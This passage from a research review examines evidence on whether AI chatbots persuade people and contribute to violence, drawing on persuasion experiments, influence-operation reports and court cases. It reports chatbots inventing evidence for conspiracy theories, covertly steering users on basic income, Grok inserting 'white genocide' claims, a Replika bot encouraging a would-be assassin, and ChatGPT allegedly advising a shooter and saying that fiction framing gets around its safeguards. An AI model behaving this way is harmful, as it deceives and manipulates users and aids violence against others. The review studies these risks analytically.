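In a more recent preliminary test by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.56 SD on paid survey participants with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. In the main study, which recruited registered voters by email in three states, a single conversation had the effect of 0.36 SD mentioned earlier. Most of this research relies on regular survey participants, who may be easier to persuade than other people, though the two tests could have differed in other ways. When a chatbot inserted its arguments into people's everyday use of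 it over eight weeks, the effect was only about a tenth as large as that of a single conversation.

### Conspiracy beliefs in both directions

Believing that a group is secretly plotting harm is closer to hostility than holding a view on the minimum wage is, so experiments on conspiracy theories test beliefs more like those that preceded attacks in Myanmar and England. Most of these experiments have tested whether chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

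Conversations with a language model can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against.

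The ordinary GPT-4o did almost as well at promoting the theories, raising belief by 11.9 points, and it rarely refused. One participant began 49 per cent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, it fell to 10 per cent.

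Corrections generally worked well. In the experiment with the unprotected model, they left people 5.8 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But everyone the model had misled received a correction immediately, while outside an experiment a person might hear one weeks later or never.

The researchers also tested four of the most advanced models at the time. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Whether a model will mislead people when instructed to therefore depends on how its developer trained it, not just on its ability.

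Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. Its effect fell to 4.6 points when it promoted a theory and stayed at 11.0 points when it debunked one. The instruction did not remove the danger, because a model can still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

People were more cautious about sharing their new beliefs. After a conversation with Claude or Grok in favour of a theory, the share willing to post in support of it rose by 8 to 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Across all four models, conversations against a theory reduced that share by 24 points. If this pattern holds on real platforms, models may be better at convincing people of a theory than at getting them to spread it. But the posts were hypothetical, and people who don't post about a false belief may still act on it.

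All of these participants began unsure, so the experiments didn't test how a model would affect committed believers. The theories also covered subjects such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and secrets at a US air base. Someone can believe that the government is hiding something at the base without wishing to hurt anyone.

Rumours just after an attack are more dangerous, as the false name that circulated after the Southport murders showed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two American shootings, the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants included 472 people who suspected a conspiracy in the first case and 1,042 in the second. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro in the first case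 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second to try to talk them out of it.

Belief fell about seven points more than it did among people who chatted about pets. The conversations also reduced belief more than a list of verified facts did. After the attempt on Trump, when little information was available, the model gave less evidence and more advice to be patient and check sources. But in 34 conversations after Kirk's murder, the model produced the false claim that he had not been killed.

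### Petitions, donations and hostility

People's opinions and actions can change independently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both in 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 encouraged them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

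The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act led more of them to sign, and a mixture of all the approaches produced the most signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

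Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already did. This matters because one suggested route to violence is getting people who already hold dangerous views to act on them, and a survey of opinions could miss a chatbot that did this. However, signing a petition is legal, quick and almost free of risk, so these percentages can't be used to predict how many people a chatbot could move to attack someone.

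In another experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

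After Kirk's murder, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked participants whether their own side could justify using violence, threats or harassment against political opponents. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 among people whose conspiracy beliefs the model had challenged, and 12.0 among those who had talked about pets. Support was already so low that the conversations could hardly have reduced it, and the experiment did not test whether a model could increase it.

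Experiments on political hostility have the same limitation. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked about immigration for five minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. For *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers told their chatbot to remain respectful and checked that it stayed civil even when users were hostile. The conversations made people less hostile in the first study and less polarised in the second. None of the experiments described here instructed a model to make people hate a group, and it would be hard to justify one that did.

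Researchers can measure how people treat a group without putting anyone in danger. The experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* had participants choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party and reflecting on death, each for three minutes, and then do what they had chosen. A similar choice involving an ethnic minority would reveal more about hostility than a question about policy, and researchers could use it to test whether a chatbot's corrections of a hateful rumour change how people behave.

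## From an experimental effect to a population effect

Experiments on language models measure how much people change their minds after talking with a model. Estimating the effect on a population also requires knowing how many people would have such a conversation, how long its effect would last, and how much opposing arguments would offset it.

### The arithmetic

These quantities combine as follows:

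population effect = (effect on people who take part × share of people reached × share of those who engage × share of the effect that lasts) − counter-persuasion

In a hypothetical campaign, a chatbot raises support for a policy by 10 percentage points among people who talk to it. The campaign reaches half of all voters and one in ten of those starts a conversation, so 5 per cent of voters take part. After a month, 40 per cent of the effect remains, and overall support has risen by 10 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.2 percentage points. In a country with 50 million voters, that is 100,000 people. If an equally persuasive chatbot for the other side engages 4 per cent of voters, it takes away 0.16 points and leaves a gain of 0.04, or 20,000 people.

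A gain of 0.2 points would make no difference to most elections but could decide a very close one. The gain depends on how long before the vote people have the conversation. In the comparison of AI with human experts, only about 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would cut the gain to 0.075 points. If everyone had the conversation just before voting, the effect would have no time to fade, and the gain would be 0.5 points.

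The calculation assumes that people who choose to talk to the chatbot are as easy to persuade as paid participants in an experiment. Velez and colleagues doubt this. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably among the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

### The cost of persuading one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's point that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because participants have already agreed to read or listen.

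To measure acceptance, the researchers had some Americans discuss college fees for immigrants without legal status with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chat and the video each raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. To measure the cost of getting people to receive the message, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including computing costs. If one conversation in 20 produces a lasting supporter, as the 5-point effect implies, each supporter costs $74. Paying people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a survey website reduced it to $48.

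For the video, they used a price of $50 per thousand views and assumed that an advertisement has 1 per cent of its experimental effect in real life, where people pay less attention. That works out at one supporter per 2,000 views, or $100 per supporter.

Chatbots therefore look cheaper, but only because of the 1 per cent assumption. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted, and the median was 14 per cent. At the median, the video would cost about $7 per supporter. The researchers applied no such discount to the chatbot, although people who came from Meta engaged less with it than survey participants did. They acknowledge both assumptions, and the comparison depends too heavily on them to show which method is cheaper.

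Their figures on uptake are more informative. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a much greater threat of mass persuasion than ordinary campaigning, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

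### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A biased chatbot would not need advertisements to reach people if they already asked it about politics. In February 2026, 13 per cent of US adults said they got news from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Two months later, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56 per cent said they never used chatbots for information about politics. In Britain, a survey by the AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 13 per cent of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election.

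Politics makes up a much smaller share of what people say to chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had shared or agreed to release. Only 3.9 per cent touched on politics, even though the definition included help with government forms and benefits. Among the political messages, 65 per cent asked for information or an explanation, and 9 per cent expressed an opinion or argued for one. Most people who raise politics therefore want help rather than the kind of debate that a persuasion experiment sets up.

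Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations with its model, Claude, from one week in September. Politics and social issues came up in 5.75 per cent of American conversations, and elections or voting in 0.51 per cent. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01 per cent. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks. Anthropic's *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which covers April and May, found that 3 per cent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

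These shares rise sharply when people are about to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 per cent of American conversations on Election Day in November were about elections or voting, ten times the September figure. Most users wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding. Voters often have no firm opinion on these contests and hear little about them from campaigns, so a biased answer would probably have more effect there than in a race for president. The bias would not have to be deliberate. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the vote that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

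### A test in everyday use

The best available test of this arithmetic is the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot secretly argued about universal basic income for eight weeks. The researchers paid 3,160 people to use the chatbot, and those in the trial had to have at least ten conversations a week. They chose basic income partly because people often ask about jobs and money, which gives the chatbot a natural opening. But after five weeks, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, the chatbot had never mentioned basic income to 40 per cent of these people.

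Limited reach explains only part of why the effect was so small. Assigning people to the persuasive chatbot raised the share who received its argument by 51 percentage points. If those people had been persuaded as much as people who had a single open debate, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The actual average effect was 0.034 SD, less than a fifth of that.

The remaining gap probably reflects how little the chatbot said. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. It was larger among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, though these people may have differed in other ways. A forecast that multiplies the effect of a long debate by the number of chatbot users will therefore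 be far too high, even if it excludes people who never see the argument.

### Small shifts and rare violence

An average effect too small to matter in most elections could still matter for violence, because attackers come from among the most hostile people in a population. Suppose that hostility to a minority follows a bell curve, and that people attack only if their hostility is more than 4 standard deviations (SD) above the average. About 32 people per million are above that threshold. If everyone's hostility rises by 0.1 SD, people who were between 3.9 and 4 SD cross it too, and the number rises by about half, to 48 per million. The same shift would increase the number above 2 SD by only about a quarter, because on a bell curve a small shift makes a larger proportional difference the further the threshold is above the average.

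The starting figure is realistic, since German records of anti-refugee incidents imply a similar rate. In a country of Germany's size, the shift would add about 1,350 attackers. Even a much smaller shift of 0.03 SD in everyone's hostility would raise the number of people beyond 4 SD by about 13 per cent. A shift that small would look like a null result in a trial such as Meta's.

This argument assumes that everyone's hostility shifts by the same amount. The table shows what happens if the shift differs from person to person, again for a bell curve and a threshold of 4 SD.

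| Change in hostility | Change in the average (SD) | People beyond 4 SD, per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 |
| Everyone rises by 0.1 SD | 0.1 | 48 |
| Everyone except the most hostile 2 per cent rises by 0.1 SD | 0.1 | 32 |
| A random tenth of the population rises by 1 SD | 0.1 | 163 |
| The spread grows by 5 per cent | 0 | 70 |

Three of these changes raise the average by the same amount, but the number of potential attackers stays the same in one and grows fivefold in another. In the last row, the number more than doubles although the average does not change, as in Bursztyn and colleagues' model of the Russian network VK. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only the average effect.

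Velez and colleagues found that the effect of the secret arguments did not depend on how strongly people had felt about basic income beforehand. The open debate, if anything, had less effect on people with stronger views. But a trial of 3,160 people would include, on average, 0.1 people beyond 4 SD, so it provides almost no evidence about people that extreme. Surveys can't easily measure the shape of the distribution that far out either. If extreme hostility is more common than a bell curve implies, a shift of 0.1 SD may increase the number of people beyond 4 SD by far less than half. Under the Laplace distribution, a standard alternative with fatter tails, the increase is about 15 per cent.

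The argument also treats the threshold for attacking as fixed. In Rwanda it was not, because the government let people know that they could kill without punishment. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3.9 SD has the same effect as raising everyone's hostility by 0.1 SD, so a change in norms could produce the extra attackers without changing anyone's opinion. The threshold can also rise, for example if the police respond to threats by guarding mosques and refugee shelters, and attacks may then fall while hostility grows.

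Finally, the argument assumes that hostile attitudes cause attacks. They presumably contribute, but so do opportunity, alcohol, friends who are willing to join in, and orders from a commander. If these other factors account for half of the variation in people's readiness to attack, a shift of 0.1 SD in hostility raises the number of attackers by about a third instead of a half. Attacks fell after Germany's law against online hate, but a large survey found no improvement in opinions of refugees, which is a reason not to rely on attitudes alone.

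The tail argument is therefore a good reason not to infer safety from a small average effect. But it is not a reliable basis for predicting the number of attacks, because the prediction depends mostly on unmeasured facts about the most hostile people.

### Whether AI misinformation will find an audience

The need to reach people is also central to the dispute over AI and misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of generative AI are overblown. Like Budak and colleagues, they think demand matters most. They point out that false stories were already easy to produce and find, yet few people outside a small, distrustful or strongly partisan group read them. In their view, more supply would not create more demand, and people's attention is limited.

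They make a similar case about quality. Photoshop could already produce convincing fakes, and most people would not see better ones because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. AI can also help journalists. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. The main cost of personalised messages is in reaching people, and AI does little to reduce it.

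Research since 2023 supports their claims about attention more than their claims about persuasion. They expected political messages to keep having small effects because persuasion is difficult, but chatbots have since been very persuasive in experiments. Simon accepts this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) and calls it "pretty big news". He now describes persuasiveness as the easy part and getting someone's attention as the hard part. The low response to Chen and colleagues' advertisements and the eight-week trial both support his view that attention is hard to get.

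The argument is less reassuring about violence, since attackers may well come from that small group. Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports, so people who want such stories can easily find one. That may be true of partisan news, but specific details mattered after the Southport murders, when a false name was given, and in Ethiopia, where a professor's address was. The researchers concede that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

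Schroeder and colleagues worry that AI could create fake crowds, which is a different risk from better arguments or more false stories. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. If 20 strangers independently report the same thing, that is some evidence for it, but if one operator controls all 20 accounts, the reader has heard from only one source. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. AI agents could each have a different history, style and schedule, test which messages work, and stay in a community for months.

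This partly avoids the problem of attention, because the agents can join discussions that people are already reading and do not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation about politics. They also do not have to change anyone's opinion. In the earlier example of 100 men who would each join an attack only if they expected 50 others to come, some convincing fake accounts promising to be there could be enough to make them join. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that such agents could work at the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins.

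Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and report no measured effect of a swarm on opinions or behaviour. In their main historical example, Russia's fake accounts on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the limits of human operators, who are slow and expensive. But the accounts also failed to reach most people, and AI agents that write faster would not solve that unless they were also better at joining communities or getting platforms to promote their posts.

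Many campaigns use AI without being swarms, so evidence on this question is easy to misread. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that people largely direct, and from human-led campaigns that use AI to write posts. The discovery of a campaign that isn't a swarm shows that propagandists find AI useful, but not that autonomous agents can simulate public agreement.

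The two sides are mostly arguing about different threats. Simon, Altay and Mercier have the better evidence on mass persuasion. They argue that a flood of false stories is less dangerous than feared, but they don't address whether a fake crowd can change what people think their neighbours accept, and nobody has tested that for violence.

### One system in millions of conversations

A widely used chatbot differs from many separate persuaders because all of its conversations can lean the same way. Suppose a million people each discuss a policy with a different adviser, and each adviser's bias is random, typically 5 points in either direction. The biases almost cancel out, leaving an average of about 0.005 points. If they all use one system that leans by 1 point, the average bias is 1 point, or 200 times as large. X's ranked feed has already shifted its users' opinions in a common direction.

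Newspapers and television channels also give their whole audience the same slant, but they do it in public, where rivals can quote it and mock it. A chatbot words each answer differently and gives it in private, so a user who gets a slanted answer can't easily tell whether millions of others got one too. The company that runs the chatbot can also change the slant for all users at once by editing a single set of instructions.

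Clumsy attempts at manipulation are easy to spot. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Their own chatbot was much subtler, but its users still rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and said they were less inclined to keep using it. The difference was small, about 0.1 SD, and they used it just as much during the trial, though the researchers were paying them to take part. This is some evidence that manipulation drives customers away, but too little to rely on.

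Competition between assistants could limit the damage. If one assistant has 60 per cent of users and moves them a point to the left, and another has 40 per cent and moves them a point to the right, the average user moves only 0.2 points to the left, but the two groups also move apart. In the tail example, raising half the population's hostility by 0.1 SD and lowering the other half's by the same amount leaves the average unchanged but increases the number of people beyond 4 SD from 32 to 34 per million. Opposing biases may therefore have little net effect on an election but still increase the number of people most likely to be violent.

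Rival AI systems may also share the same bias. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with text meant for the software that collects training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network appears to do this, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. If several companies train their models on the same material, switching chatbots offers no protection. They also doubt that well-meaning AI agents could simply cancel out malicious swarms, because platforms tend to reward outrage and honest campaigners will not impersonate or deceive people.

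A chatbot can persuade people only through what it tells them, so outsiders can look for covert persuasion in its answers. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. A broad tilt to the left or right would be easier to find than a tilt on a single issue, because it would change answers on many subjects.

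## Generative AI in use: influence campaigns and violent incidents

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on propagandists who use ChatGPT. More recently, survivors of violent attacks and relatives of victims have sued the company over what the chatbot wrote to the attackers. Unlike the persuasion experiments, these cases involve real audiences and violence, but they have no control group. It is often easy to establish that someone used AI, but much harder to show that it changed what happened.

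### What propagandists use chatbots for

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at news sites. The Russian operators, whom OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center employed local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

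The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The centre's unwitting staff produced most of its original content. But ChatGPT did write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

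The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, write pitches to editors, and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI said both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This suggests that without ChatGPT, the operators would have needed more time or more clerks and translators, but could probably have run much the same campaigns.

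Other operations used AI to produce more of what the public saw. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda outlet. The network used ChatGPT to translate and write posts, and sometimes to generate batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. This is a simple way to simulate a crowd, although people ran the operation and the accounts were not autonomous agents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese network whose operators also hid their identities when they tried to join the American debate over data centres.

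Several campaigns tried to borrow the credibility of experts or journalists. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the institute put real researchers' names on work that was not theirs. This approach is quite different from the persuasion experiments, in which a chatbot argues with one person at length, because a propagandist who gets an article into a newspaper can reach readers without getting them to talk to a chatbot.

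### How far the campaigns travelled

OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 operation may be active on several platforms, but there is little evidence that real people pick up or widely share its content. Few operations score above Category 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

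Follower counts can make such operations look more successful than they are. OpenAI put one campaign at the low end of Category 2 even though its X account had 17,000 followers. Someone had created the account in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and then posted nothing until 2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that propagandists have hijacked, so the followers may have had no interest in the campaign.

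The October operations did better. OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5, the highest it had given to an operation it had disrupted. The main evidence for the Russian rating is that fact-checkers and governments responded. In March 2026, for example, Lupa Media's fact-checkers examined a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

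A denial shows that officials noticed a false story and thought it worth answering, but not how many people believed it. The operators also told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories. They had reason to exaggerate their success, so such claims need outside confirmation.

The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, or roughly six a month. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers who might have seen a link, but the follower count doesn't measure how many people read an article. The operation's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies.

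The ratings are therefore fairly good evidence that people saw the video, but almost no evidence that it persuaded them. Nobody surveyed Ecuadorians before and after they saw it, or compared viewers with similar people who had not seen it. The ratings also do not separate the effect of ranking from that of followers and reshares. Much of the video's audience may have come from TikTok's recommender, but only TikTok could determine how much.

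### What developers cannot see

OpenAI's reports cover only the campaigns it detects, and detection depends partly on the operators' mistakes. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Russians used ChatGPT to write updates to their bosses, and that these updates revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If they had used a word processor instead, OpenAI would have known much less.

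A single developer also sees only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for other companies' software. Propagandists can also download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no developer can monitor them. The number of campaigns in these reports is therefore a minimum, and careless operators may be overrepresented. OpenAI is also judging the harm done with its own product, although outsiders can examine the fact-checks and denials.

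### AI content in elections

Researchers have also collected examples of AI content from public sources, without relying on an AI developer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not punish real ones. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

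This is evidence against the idea that AI made a new kind of election deception possible in 2024. It does not measure how any of the items affected voters, and a collection of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody recognised. Software for generating video and voices has also improved since then, so a fake that would have been expensive to make in 2024 may now cost very little.

### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

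The English case R v Chail is firmer evidence about individual violence than the American lawsuits, because a judge has heard the evidence and made findings. On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail told him he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month messaging "Sarai", a companion he had created in the app Replika. He pleaded guilty to three offences, and in October 2023 the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, according to the legal blogger obiterj (2023).

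Some of the chatbot's messages did encourage Chail. He told it he was an assassin, then asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, and it said no. When he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it said that would be all right. On Christmas Eve it agreed that they would be united in death. Chail later told a psychiatrist that this prospect had been quite a big motive.

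The psychiatrist treating Chail thought that a man so lonely, depressed and suicidal would have been particularly vulnerable to encouragement from a chatbot. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions. The two psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, so their similar views on the chatbot carry some weight. But their opinions concern one man, and nobody could observe what he would have done without the chatbot.

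The dates show that the chatbot did not give him the idea. Hilliard (2023) found in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that Chail had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. Chail was angry about the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, where British-led troops had shot unarmed Indians. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December.

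The chatbot also discouraged him. On 11 December, when Chail wrote that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he had remembered this while hiding in the grounds and had given himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan for this reason. The BBC (2023) reported that Chail had been in the grounds for about two hours when the officer saw him. He must have changed his mind at the very end of that time, because he had sent about thirty people a video announcing the assassination only four minutes before the officer saw him.

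Chail's case is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can encourage someone already planning violence, but weaker evidence that this encouragement made his attempt more likely. If his account is right, messages from the same chatbot also helped end the attempt.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The survivors and relatives also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attacker.

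OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police about the banned account.

The claims about what ChatGPT wrote to the Tumbler Ridge shooter are still allegations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones, one of which relied on unnamed sources. According to the magazine, the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on how to improve it. It also reportedly wrote that she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

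On 3 December a federal judge in California refused to keep the conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. She said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT replied to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that relays TechCrunch's reporting.

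Those totals do not show whether the chatbot contributed, because a system can refuse 1,800 requests and still give dangerous help in a few other replies. So many refusals also suggest that the user kept asking for things the company considered unacceptable, which could support the claim that the company should have noticed her.

The lawsuits also combine two claims about what would have prevented the killings. One is that the attacker might not have killed anyone if ChatGPT had answered differently. The other is that the police might have stopped her if OpenAI had alerted them. The second could be true even if the conversations had no influence on her, because they would still have been a warning. A court could therefore hold OpenAI responsible without finding that the chatbot persuaded her.

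### Other suits against OpenAI

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 has led to several similar suits. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow says the chatbot helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and she argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In October 2026 a woman injured in the shooting also sued, as DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*.

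Encouraging an attack and helping to plan one are different kinds of influence. Someone who has already decided to kill may use a chatbot to look up practical details, much as they might use a search engine. That could make the attack deadlier without changing what the person wants. This would be a serious harm, but experiments on persuasion would not measure it.

A North Carolina suit fits the threat model of individual reinforcement more closely. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a man alleges that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusion that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing in a divorce. He says it then drew up a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment. If he can prove this, the conversations contributed to both her motive and her method. The suit is recent, and a complaint gives only one side's account. To judge whether the chatbot strengthened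 the delusion, a court would need to know what she believed before she first mentioned it to ChatGPT.

### Why the cases give no rate

According to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the North Carolina case is the tenth in under two years in which someone has accused ChatGPT of abetting a homicide, although the husband in this case survived. The ten accusations cannot show how dangerous ChatGPT is, because many killers would use a popular chatbot even if it had no effect on them.

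Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and that one in 100,000 of them, or 5,000 people, would kill someone in a given year even without it. If the chatbot raised everyone's risk by 2 per cent, there would be 100 more killers. Investigators who read all 5,100 chat histories might find many alarming conversations, but they could not tell which 100 people would otherwise have killed nobody. The chatbot might instead lower everyone's risk by 2 per cent, which would save 100 lives, but no court would examine the conversations that prevented those killings.

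The number of accusations could also be far below the number of real cases. An accusation arises only when somebody finds the conversations, thinks they mattered and hires a lawyer. A killer may have deleted the conversations, or the police may never have looked for them.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be around 560,000 people. Most people with such illnesses never attack anyone, and many of these users would have been ill without a chatbot. The estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT agreed with a delusion instead of questioning it, which matters most for this threat model.

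Developers could measure that directly. When a company replaces a model, most of its users switch at about the same time, so the company could count how often the old and new versions endorsed a violent or delusional plan in similar conversations just before and just after the change. Experiments with volunteers could not easily measure this, because few people planning violence would take part. Linking the change to actual attacks would be much harder than counting endorsements, because attacks are so rare.

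### AI content and violence by groups

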